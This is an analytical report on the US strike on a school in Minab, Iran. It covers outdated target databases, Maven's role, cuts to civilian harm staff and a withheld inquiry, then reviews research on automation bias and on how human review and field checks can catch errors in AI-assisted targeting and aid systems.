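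In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in a digital tool. Commanders never saw the note because the tool had no link to the database from which the US military develops its targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, explains that this database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is replacing it with an automated system called MARS, but that work is years behind schedule. GAO pointed out long-standing faults in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

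The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the Minab building several times but that nobody updated the database. If each review gave the entry a new "last reviewed" date, the entry would have looked current to the next reader even though its description was still wrong.

The age of the images does not fully explain the error. The New York Times, cited by The Decoder, found that the images behind the strike were seven years old, so they dated from about 2019. By then the painted walls and the football pitch had been visible for about a year. If the figure is right, the old images already showed a school, and newer ones would have helped only if somebody had asked whether the navy still used the building.

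Albergotti (2026) calls the changes subtle in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor based on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. By this account, reviewers who did not compare recent photographs with older ones had little reason for doubt. But the analyst in 2019 did spot the changes, and there was plenty of evidence outside the images, such as the Iranian business listings where Reuters found the school.

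### The strike and the number of dead

The provincial governor said the school was struck at 10.45 a.m., an hour after the campaign began, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Classes were under way. Erfan counts two Tomahawks, as does Crust News in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). In July, an Associated Press article that 95.5 WSB published as *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) still described the number of munitions and the complete list of the dead as unknown.

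Published death tolls differ. The prosecutor in Minab gives a final count of 156, which Crust News breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, the bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iranian state media reported 168, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Early in the war, ProPublica reported more than 165 dead and nearly 100 wounded, citing Iranian health officials, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave at least 175 dead.

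Erfan reports Bloomberg's figure as at least 123 children. That is three more than the prosecutor's count of pupils, and the extra three may be children whom Iranian officials presume dead but whose remains nobody has found. A UN fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two US strikes, 22 of them in the city of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. Most of these figures seem to come from Iranian authorities, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The prosecutor's count is the best available because the prosecutor gave it late and said who the victims were.

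### Three claims about Maven

Within days, critics blamed AI. Albergotti's sources rejected this in March. They said the compound would have come from the list of fixed sites that US Central Command had built up over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to help with unknown or moving targets. By their account, people had missed the changes in the satellite images, and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have prevented it.

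Bloomberg's September investigation cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. In Erfan's retelling, they describe several failures that made one another worse: outdated intelligence and satellite images, cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Maven had cut the time staff needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but in the article AI is one of several causes. Crust News lists much the same causes from an October report about the review, but Bloomberg is the source of both accounts, so they don't independently confirm each other.

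Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines make it seem, because "AI was to blame" can mean different things. One meaning is that Maven misread an image, for instance by labelling classrooms as barracks, but no public account includes evidence of that. The building was already on a list, so no classifier had to find it, and the 60% recognition rate from the 2024 tests is not relevant. A log of whether a classifier ever processed an image of the school, and what label it gave, would show whether Maven made this error.

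It could also mean that Maven passed on a bad record, and the evidence for this is stronger. The New York Times reported in March that, according to the preliminary inquiry, Central Command took the coordinates for the strike from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose data still described the building as naval. Bloomberg's account implies that Maven's users could see the entry. Palantir's statement fits this version, in which the software worked as designed and helped people act faster on a wrong entry.

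It is unclear how far Maven also promoted the entry. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that the language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti writes that Maven can suggest targets, but describes the language models as scanning and summarising documents. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises further Bloomberg reporting, quotes Pentagon officials insisting that Maven does not select targets independently. All of these accounts could be true if the software ranked the suggestions and a person made the choice.

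The remaining possibility is that staff wrongly expected Maven to catch an outdated entry. Bloomberg reported that some Central Command personnel did expect this, and that Maven did not flag the Minab record. The claim rests on officials describing an unpublished review, and the number of personnel is unclear. It still deserves the most attention from anyone approving such a system, because this mistaken expectation would make AI a cause of the strike even if every part of the software worked as designed. People may skip a check if they believe the software has already done it. Albergotti's sources largely answer the claim about misread images but say little about what the staff assumed. Training manuals, contracts and messages between the users and Palantir could show what the company had led them to expect.

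### The checks before the strike

Besides the legal checks that come before a commander's decision, US doctrine provides for target vetting, a check before a strike that the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Other checks exist as well, and the public record on them is thin:

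| Check | What it should catch | What is known about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Target vetting | Wrong or outdated intelligence | Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but whether it used vetting is unclear (The Decoder) |
| Staff review in the last 24 to 48 hours | Any sign that a target is not legitimate | Usual practice; what the reviewers saw is not public (Albergotti) |
| Comparison of old and new images by software | New walls, entrances or buildings | Follows only if a reviewer flags an anomaly; whether anyone did is unclear (Albergotti) |
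| Civilian harm review | Schools, hospitals and homes at or near the target | No civilian harm official reviewed the site (Erfan) |

The middle two checks are in the wrong order for this kind of error. Software can easily compare two images of every site on a list, but usually no one runs the comparison until someone becomes suspicious. A reviewer who had only the old image and the old description would have had no reason to suspect an error.

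Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of military focus on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If he is right, the military gave faster software to a workforce that was already short of people able to question its output.

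According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, the UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified it adequately. This detail does not appear in the leaks about the Pentagon's review. The United States could have relied on both this intelligence and the outdated entry. The two go out of date at very different speeds, since a building may keep its use for decades while a commander can leave within the hour. Confirming one also does not confirm the other, so even a correct report that the commander was there would not have shown that the building was a school.

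### The cuts to civilian harm staff

The Pentagon had built a programme for this problem. In August 2021 a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, and the following year the department adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan. ProPublica reports that about 200 people worked on it, some 30 of them at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon. Before a campaign they were to map where civilians live and what they use, and update the no-strike list. Afterwards they were to help find out what had gone wrong and use the lessons in training.

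Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department cut about 90% of the programme. Erfan says fewer than 20 people remained. At Central Command, a team of ten shrank to one. ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign, which Erfan does not mention. The difference may not matter for Minab if, as Bloomberg's sources say, none of these officials reviewed the site.

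Former staff told ProPublica that, with the programme intact, planning to protect civilians in Iran would have begun months before the war. A school that public maps had shown for years is the kind of place their update of the no-strike list should have picked up. It is still unknown whether the school was on that list. The Washington Post, cited in a later ProPublica article, reported that it was on a US target list. If the school was on both lists, a simple comparison would have exposed the conflict.

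It is unclear how much difference the cuts made. In the later article, current and former staff said that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths. The wrong entry also stayed in place through the programme's best years, from 2022 to early 2025, though the staff may have had no reason to look at Minab then. Critics of the programme argue that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. The Minab case weakens the first argument, because the existing procedures did not catch the error. The cuts certainly removed an additional group of people whose job was to ask whether a target might be civilian.

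### Inquiries and a withheld report

Erfan reports that some Pentagon personnel understood within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial internal investigation also pointed to US responsibility. On 7 March, President Trump said Iran was responsible, and on 8 March the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk hitting the area next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

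The military assesses strikes in stages. Zachary Cohen of CNN reported in July that staff had finished the first two within a week. These cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit and damaged its intended target, and they showed that the strike was American. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to determine what happened. Cohen's three sources said leaders had held off on ordering this stage for months. One official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation".

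A separate inquiry began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Interviews can establish what people believed on the day, but only the image review could show which pictures were available and what was in them. That evidence matters most for judging how the database, the reviewers and the software performed.

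In March, more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth about AI's role in choosing targets, and six Democratic senators demanded an explanation of the strike. In July, senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week to disclose the investigation's findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, had called the investigation complex and promised to publish its results. He later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

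In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections, although it had been almost complete for months. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published it. Until it does, any account of how far the images, the people and the software were each at fault relies on leaks that outsiders cannot check.

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a missile that missed the base and hit the school by accident. It said the school was clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use.

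The mission found that the planners were reckless because they aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, and that their failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence. It did not find that they knew children were inside, though readers could take that from Anzalone (2026), who writes in *UN Report* that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". The mission drew on satellite images, videos, documents and interviews with 73 people, which covered Iran's own abuses as well as the strikes. The US government did not answer its requests for information. Civil society groups that the mission considered credible said outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation, but the mission had no access to the target records. The State Department said it did not find the report credible.

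### What the military changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Palantir describes a function that can "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The military also gives the software more public information about civilian activity around targets, and it has tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times had suggested a similar check, an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps followed by human review of any mismatches.

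These changes address the claim that staff relied on a check that did not exist, but they do not prove it, since a company might add the function after any disaster of this kind. They also leave the older fault in place, because Maven cannot correct the official target database. If the new function flags a building listed as naval that looks like a school, and an analyst agrees, the analyst must still get the database changed. Otherwise the correction stays in one system and the error in another, as happened in 2019, and the next planner to use the database directly would still find a naval base.

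There are no public figures on how many outdated entries the new functions find or how many correct ones they flag by mistake. Palantir's claim that the functions catch what people miss could encourage the reliance that Bloomberg's sources described. Before depending on the functions, a commander would need results from tests on sites known to have changed use.

### Dating, reconciling and blocking

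The fault at Minab can occur in any system that acts on images and stored records. An approving official can look for it without understanding the software, and can start by checking dates. Each entry should show the date of the newest evidence for its current description, such as the day a satellite took the image or an inspector visited. The date of the last review is not a substitute, as the repeated reviews at Minab show. When software combines several sources, the official needs the date of each, because a damage map made two days after a storm may use ten-year-old building outlines.

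A simple calculation shows how quickly old entries become dangerous. If a share *c* of listed sites passes from military to civilian use each year, then:

share outdated after *t* years = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*t*

Suppose *c* is 0.5%, or one site in 200 a year. In a list of 1,000 targets, about 34 would be civilian after seven years without an update, and about 5 after one year. Real changes will not be this regular, and nobody has published the true rate for Iran. But even a slow rate of change produces dozens of errors when an army strikes 1,000 sites in a day using records that are several years old.

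How long an entry can be relied on depends on what it describes. The limit might be minutes for a mobile launcher and weeks for a damage map. The people responsible should set a limit for each kind of entry before they are under pressure to act.

Next, the sources have to be compared. The target database and the analyst's tool contradicted each other for years, and no one was in a position to notice. Software can find such conflicts by matching each entry against other databases, public maps and recent images. The comparison needs sources that got their information separately, because two databases that copied the same old entry will agree even if it is wrong. Public maps can be wrong or deliberately false, since an army could mark its barracks as a school. A conflict should therefore lead to a fresh look at the site. Whoever resolves it should record the reason and correct every database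 that held the wrong description.

Finally, if an entry is too old or in dispute, the system should block the action until a named person clears it. An on-screen warning is weaker, because a planner with hundreds of targets to finish can dismiss it with a click. Blocking will delay some legitimate strikes. The delay is usually acceptable for fixed sites such as naval bases, which will still be there the next day, and Minab was on the list as a fixed site. Delay is a bigger problem for moving targets, but their images are likely to be recent, so they are less likely to be blocked.

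In aid, the harmful action is often refusing help. If an agency froze every payment based on an old record, it would punish families for its own poor data. It should instead stop anyone from turning a household down because of an outdated map, and arrange a visit or a phone call.

An official can test the whole system by planting entries known to be outdated and counting how many it stops. If the check caught 80% of the 34 outdated entries in the list of 1,000 targets and wrongly stopped 5% of the current ones, it would hold about 75 entries, 27 of them outdated, and let about seven outdated entries through. A small team could examine the held entries in a day or two.

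## Making human review catch errors

When a system blocks a doubtful entry or flags a new case, a person usually has to approve or reject the system's decision. This review catches errors only if the reviewer can reach a different answer from the software's, which requires other evidence, enough time and the power to refuse. A reviewer with a long queue and only the software's output can still sign off every case, and the records will look the same as those from a careful review.

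### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should have corrected it. Sometimes they act on a wrong output, as when an analyst approves a strike on a lorry that the software labelled a missile launcher. Sometimes they do nothing because the software raised no alert, as when a relief worker passes over a collapsed house that a damage map left unmarked. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that the bias can erode people's control over a system even when they are "in the loop".

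Air defence crews have erred both by trusting faulty automation and by overruling correct automation. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which faulty automatic tracking and identification by US Patriot missile systems contributed to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that when the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Psychologists call this rejection of good automated advice algorithm aversion. If an agency only warns its staff against trusting the software, its reviewers may start rejecting correct flags.

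### Experiments with aircraft, enemies and faces

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted chance of a change was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little, and 16% among those who knew most.

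Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who can't do a task has good reason to take advice, and changing an answer can correct a mistake as well as cause one. The 23% therefore measures how much the advice influenced people and is not an error rate.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test in 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check each aircraft against a guide. Across all trials, including those with correct advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8% and 18%.

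The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following advice only if they changed their answer. They say they analyzed only advice that contradicted the first answer, but the 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number expected if they had included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% = 519). In that case, a cadet whose first answer was correct, and who kept it when the AI agreed, would count as averse to algorithms.

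The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The advice was no better in those rounds, because the researchers had set its accuracy at random. It is sensible to consider test results, but this means an inflated accuracy figure can mislead careful staff too.

People defer to an AI's opinion much more often when they have nothing to check it against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 558 people play a simulated drone operator. Each person briefly saw eight images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then saw one of them again without its symbol and had to recall which it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the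 laboratory and 67% online. In the laboratory, 72% of first answers were correct, but only 54% of final answers were correct when the robot had disagreed. Online, the figures were 65% and 41%.

When the robot agreed, people who kept their answers became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not imitate real targeting. It tested memory, and the participants were not soldiers. The task is a fair model of a reviewer who sees a blurred shape and the software's answer, but a poor model of one who can open a second image.

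Expertise helps reviewers resist automation bias, but not reliably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, and other studies that did so found much weaker bias. Many participants in the remaining studies were online workers with no stake in the answer. But *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not reported. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As a classifier improves, its remaining errors may therefore become harder for reviewers to catch.

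*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem in face recognition. The researchers showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of photographs of different people that four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, without revealing the algorithm's answer. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that passed only a loose threshold and 21% of those that passed a strict one. The two people in a false match that passes a strict threshold look very much alike, so reviewers are more likely to confuse them too.

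The strict threshold is still safer overall. In a million comparisons of different people, about 1,000 false matches would pass the loosest setting and about 10 the strictest. After review, roughly 90 and two would remain. But reviewers who catch nine errors in ten at the loosest setting may catch a smaller share at a stricter one, so an official can't assume the rate will hold. At the strict setting, the share of errors that reviewers accepted also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. A buyer choosing between two image classifiers could compare how many of each one's errors get past reviewers, because the classifier with slightly more errors may make errors that people can see.

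### The object without a box

Maven's yellow boxes report detections and also direct an analyst's eyes, which makes them what psychologists call cues. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) found that cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, and that the effect depended on how reliable the cues were. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis that included experiments in virtual reality, also found that useful cues narrowed attention and made people worse at finding anything without a cue. Neither study used satellite images, but they point to a clear risk that an analyst confirming a box around a launcher won't look properly at the playground beside it.

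People may find it easier to delete a wrong box than to notice a missing one. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), people labelling faces did better with software that flagged too much than with software that flagged too little. This supports setting a low detection threshold when reviewers have time to check the extra boxes. But where false detections are as common as Maven's were in Ukraine, reviewers could spend their whole shift deleting boxes.

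Software can also explain its answers, but this can mislead reviewers. In *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge building damage from satellite images taken before and after disasters, and gave them advice that supposedly came from an AI. Explanations that gave a cause for the damage helped people when the AI was wrong. But when the AI rated the degree of damage correctly and pointed to the wrong place, these explanations could lead people to invent a justification for the error.

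### A time budget

Suppose twenty reviewers work a twelve-hour shift on 1,000 cases. They have 240 hours between them, or 14.4 minutes per case. Twenty is also about the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting team. The time shrinks quickly under realistic conditions:

| Conditions | Minutes per case |
|---|---|
| No interruptions | 14.4 |
| Two hours of each shift go on briefings, handovers and breaks | 12 |
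| Two hours lost, and one case in ten takes an hour | 6.7 for each of the others |
| Two hours lost, and two people review every case separately | 6 |

To check a fixed military site properly, a reviewer has to find the date of the evidence behind the entry, compare a recent image with an older one, search public maps and business listings, check the no-strike list, look at the neighbouring buildings and write down the result. Staff can time this on a few dozen cases before anyone sets a quota. If it takes half an hour, the twenty reviewers can check 400 cases in a shift. Checking all 1,000 in the same time would take 50 reviewers, or 100 if two people check each one separately.

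Staff could have checked the fixed sites on the Iran target list over the months before the strikes, so the pace of the strikes does not mean that they had only minutes for each target. They cannot check moving targets that far ahead. The hours that Maven saves leave more time for checking only if staff do not use them to process more targets.

Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve people listed by Lavender were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by the Washington Post and point instead to the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, a longer review under the same rules might have approved many of the same people.

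Damage maps need a different amount of review time. At a Dewberry analyst's old rate of 36 seconds per building, twenty people could check 24,000 buildings in twelve hours. Thirty-six seconds is enough to notice a missing roof or a misplaced outline, but finding out whether floodwater entered a house requires a phone call or a visit.

A few more seconds may not help much. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins) discusses an experiment that gave workers between 10 and 25 seconds per case and deliberately included some wrong recommendations. Workers with 25 seconds followed the wrong advice less often, but the researchers reported only one statistical test, and the result barely reached statistical significance. The reason to allow several minutes is the number of things a reviewer has to look up.

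### Designing a review that can fail a case

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the software's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on meal planning in which prompts to think before relying on the AI reduced overtrust. Their own participants also answered first, though, and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. A first judgement is therefore weak protection by itself, but it leaves a record. A supervisor can count how often reviewers changed their minds to match the software and ask what new evidence they had. Doing this for every image would be impossible where targets are rare, so a unit could do it for a random share, including some images that the software did not flag. Reviewing those images would also show what the software's boxes had led reviewers to miss.

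A second source helps if it can be wrong in different ways from the first. A second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's answer, just as the satellite labellers in Manzini and colleagues' comparison did not see the drone labels. If one reviewer misses 20 of every 100 errors, an equally good reviewer working separately would miss about four of those 20, provided that the two find different cases hard. If both struggle with the same blurred images, or the second can see that the first approved, nearly all 20 could get through. A different kind of evidence, such as a phone call to the household or a recent business listing, usually helps more than another reviewer looking at the same image.

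Planting known errors among the cases shows how many of them reviewers catch. The face recognition study by Edakoth and colleagues is a good model because it used mistakes that real algorithms had made and also included genuine matches. Reviewers wrongly rejected a third of the genuine matches, which a test containing only errors would not have revealed. A military unit could plant outdated sites and misread vehicles, and an aid agency could plant houses with known damage that the map missed. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. The system has to remove every planted case before the list reaches anyone who could act on it, and testing in an exercise is safer than planting errors in a live strike list.

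A small test can't show that reviewers rarely miss errors. If they catch all of *n* planted errors, the true share they miss could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Reviewers who catch all 20 planted errors could still miss about 15% of real ones, and they would have to catch all of about 60 to lower that limit to 5%.

Reviewers also need the authority to stop a case without asking permission. A commander may have grounds to overrule them, but should do so in writing and under their own name. If refusals lead to reprimands or a backlog and approvals have no consequences, staff will learn to approve. Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation's procedures can require operators to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, in which case the organisation's leaders are at fault.

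Written reasons can have the same effect if only refusals need them. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking AI suggestions made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right value themselves. This appears to be the experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises, and it also found that people with a favourable view of AI corrected fewer errors. Approving should therefore take as much effort as refusing. In either case, the reviewer could enter the date of the newest image and the second source consulted. A refusal should require nothing more, and someone else can find the correct answer.

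Capping each reviewer's caseload keeps these rules realistic. The cap is the working time left after meetings and breaks, divided by the measured time for a full check. With ten hours left and half-hour checks, it is 20 cases a shift. When more cases arrive, a commander can add staff or postpone strikes. If the commander chooses shorter checks, they should be recorded as such, because later readers will otherwise assume that "reviewed" means a full check.

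### How a formality shows up in the numbers

An approval rate near 100% is a warning, but its meaning depends on how often the software is right. If a separate check finds that 92% of the flagged cases are correct, and reviewers approve 99.5%, then at least 7.5% of all the cases were wrong and got through:

minimum share wrongly approved = approval rate − precision

If the software is right in 92% of 1,000 cases and reviewers approve 99.5% of them, they have approved at least 75 errors. The true number could be higher, because even reviewers who approved exactly 92% might have rejected 80 correct cases and approved all 80 wrong ones. If the software were right 99.5% of the time, a 99.5% approval rate would not in itself be cause for alarm.

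Planted errors that reviewers approve are therefore better evidence. So are approvals made in less time than it takes to open the second image, identical reasons pasted into hundreds of files, and approval rates that climb towards the end of a shift. *Bias in the Loop* suggests monitoring for people who accept or reject every suggestion, though it warns that this may not change the underlying pattern. In Manzini and colleagues' 2026 study of damage labelling, single reviewers erred mainly by letting wrong labels stand. When a committee rechecked the labels they had passed, most of its changes were to buildings the reviewer had left alone. When reviewers did change a label, the committee agreed with the new one about four times in five.

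### Analysts without software

Defenders of these systems reply that people working without AI also misidentify targets and get tired, and they have evidence. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), intelligence analysts correctly told real images from AI-generated ones 72% of the time before a short training course and 82% afterwards. Guessing would score 50%. In *Psych-Occlusion* (2024), people searching aerial images for missing persons did worse as distance increased and as more of the person was hidden, and they took seconds where software takes milliseconds. Holbrook and colleagues note that US drone strikes have killed hundreds of civilians by official counts and low thousands by independent estimates, and presume that human error explains many of those deaths.

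*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from SCSP, a US think tank on technology and security, calls continued dependence on human analysts to read images a strategic vulnerability. It argues for software that detects changes across wide areas. Such software might have helped at Minab.

Human analysts make mistakes too, which is a good reason to compare a system with the people it would replace instead of with perfection, but it doesn't excuse a nominal review. If software outperforms analysts on some task, an agency can publish the figures and let the software decide, with a named official responsible for that choice. A reviewer with six minutes and no second source brings back human error without providing much of a check. Software can also repeat one mistake across a whole country before anyone notices, whereas a tired analyst gets through a limited number of cases in a day.

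An agency can largely settle whether human review catches errors by running the same cases three ways: analysts alone, software alone, and software with the planned review. The cases need a reliable record of what was there, and the reviewers need the same hours, queue and screens they will have in practice. If the reviewed results are no better than the software's own, the review is not catching errors.

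## Finding errors once a system is in use

A trial on cases with known answers shows how often a system and its reviewers make mistakes before anyone depends on them. Once the system directs payments, crews or missiles, the correct answers aren't known in advance, so errors are found only if someone goes out to look for them or if a person they harmed reaches somebody who can check.

### Why errors stay hidden

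People can't complain about a decision they don't know was made. A family just outside the areas of Florida that GiveDirectly chose for aid after Hurricane Ian probably never learned that software had scored its street. Togolese families in cantons that Novissi's satellite map wrongly ranked as better off probably didn't know about the ranking either.

Crews that follow a damage map rarely see the damaged buildings it missed, so an agency can use their reports to estimate the map's precision within days, but not its recall. If the agency then retrains the classifier on those reports, the new training data will also lack the kind of damage the classifier missed.

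Secrecy makes errors in strikes harder to find. Survivors see the wreckage, but the images, the target file and the software's output are classified. The command that holds the file may not act on reports of civilian harm. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal US Africa Command documents showing that in the first half of 2019 the command tracked seven reports of attacks in Somalia that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command acknowledged no civilian casualties there for the whole year. The teaching site 1619 Education carries the account of a man who watched a mission against the armed group al-Shabaab live on video and knew that civilians had died. He expected to face an investigation, but there was none.

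### Visiting buildings the map did not flag

The direct remedy is to visit a random sample of the unflagged cases. Take the imaginary town where a storm destroyed 4,000 of 10,000 buildings. The map flagged 3,200 of the destroyed buildings and left 6,500 buildings unflagged. Suppose inspectors visit 100 unflagged buildings at random and find 12 destroyed. The agency can then estimate how many the map missed:

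missed cases = unflagged cases × share of the sample found destroyed

That gives 780 missed buildings, and a recall of 3,200 / (3,200 + 780), or 80%. With only 100 visits, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, which puts recall between 71% and 88%. The estimate is rough, but it is based on in-person checks of houses in this disaster.

Random visits to unflagged buildings work badly where damage is rare. In the town with only 500 destroyed buildings, the map missed 100 among 9,125 unflagged ones. A hundred random visits would find one of them on average, and about a third of the time would find none. An agency can improve its odds by sending more inspectors where misses are likely, such as streets that flooded or buildings that scored just under the threshold. To estimate the total number of misses, it then has to multiply the share found destroyed in each group by the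 size of that group and add the results. It also has to check some buildings where misses seem unlikely. If inspectors visit 100 of 8,000 such buildings and find none destroyed, as many as 240 of the 8,000 could still be destroyed.

Visits to check for damage need to happen soon, because owners repair roofs and clear rubble. Nobody can visit the sites in military images, so the closest substitute is a later, sharper image of a randomly chosen patch of ground that the software searched and left unmarked.

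### Surveys and complaint lines in cash programmes

A follow-up survey can find both kinds of error in aid if it covers the right people. A list of recipients omits everyone the programme left out, so interviewers have to sample from all residents, including those in areas the map rejected. They also have to reach people without phones, who included two-thirds of women in rural Togo.

A family that spent its payment on food and a goat looks less poor a few months later, so a survey done then may wrongly count it as an inclusion error. Interviewers can ask about circumstances on the day of selection, but memories are unreliable, so a short survey before the first payment is better. The survey also needs a larger sample than one might expect. If a fifth of households are poor and interviewers reach 400 households, only about 80 of the 400 will be poor. If half of those 80 received nothing,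 the true exclusion error could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 61%.

Complaint lines cost less and run all the time, but the people who use them are likely to be people the programme already deals with, asking about a payment that hasn't arrived. A district may produce few complaints because it has few errors, but also because few people there have a phone or because nobody told them that a map was used to choose the districts. A raw count of complaints therefore can't serve as an error rate.

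Combined with a survey, it can. Suppose a survey finds 40 households that the programme wrongly left out, and 10 of them had complained. About a quarter of wrongly excluded households complain, then, and if the complaint line has upheld 60 such cases, the real number is probably nearer 240:

total errors ≈ upheld complaints / share of surveyed errors that led to a complaint

Because the survey is small, the estimate has a wide range, from about 150 to 420. It will be too low if people who find it easy to complain are also easier to interview. To use this method, an agency has to log why each person called, separating "I was never enrolled" from "my money is late", and record how many complaints it upheld.

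### The van at Barisha

For strikes, the nearest thing to a complaint is an allegation that civilians died. One such allegation has been open since 2019.

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound in Barisha, north-western Syria, where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. No public source had mentioned Maven's role until Katrina Manson's book came out in 2026.

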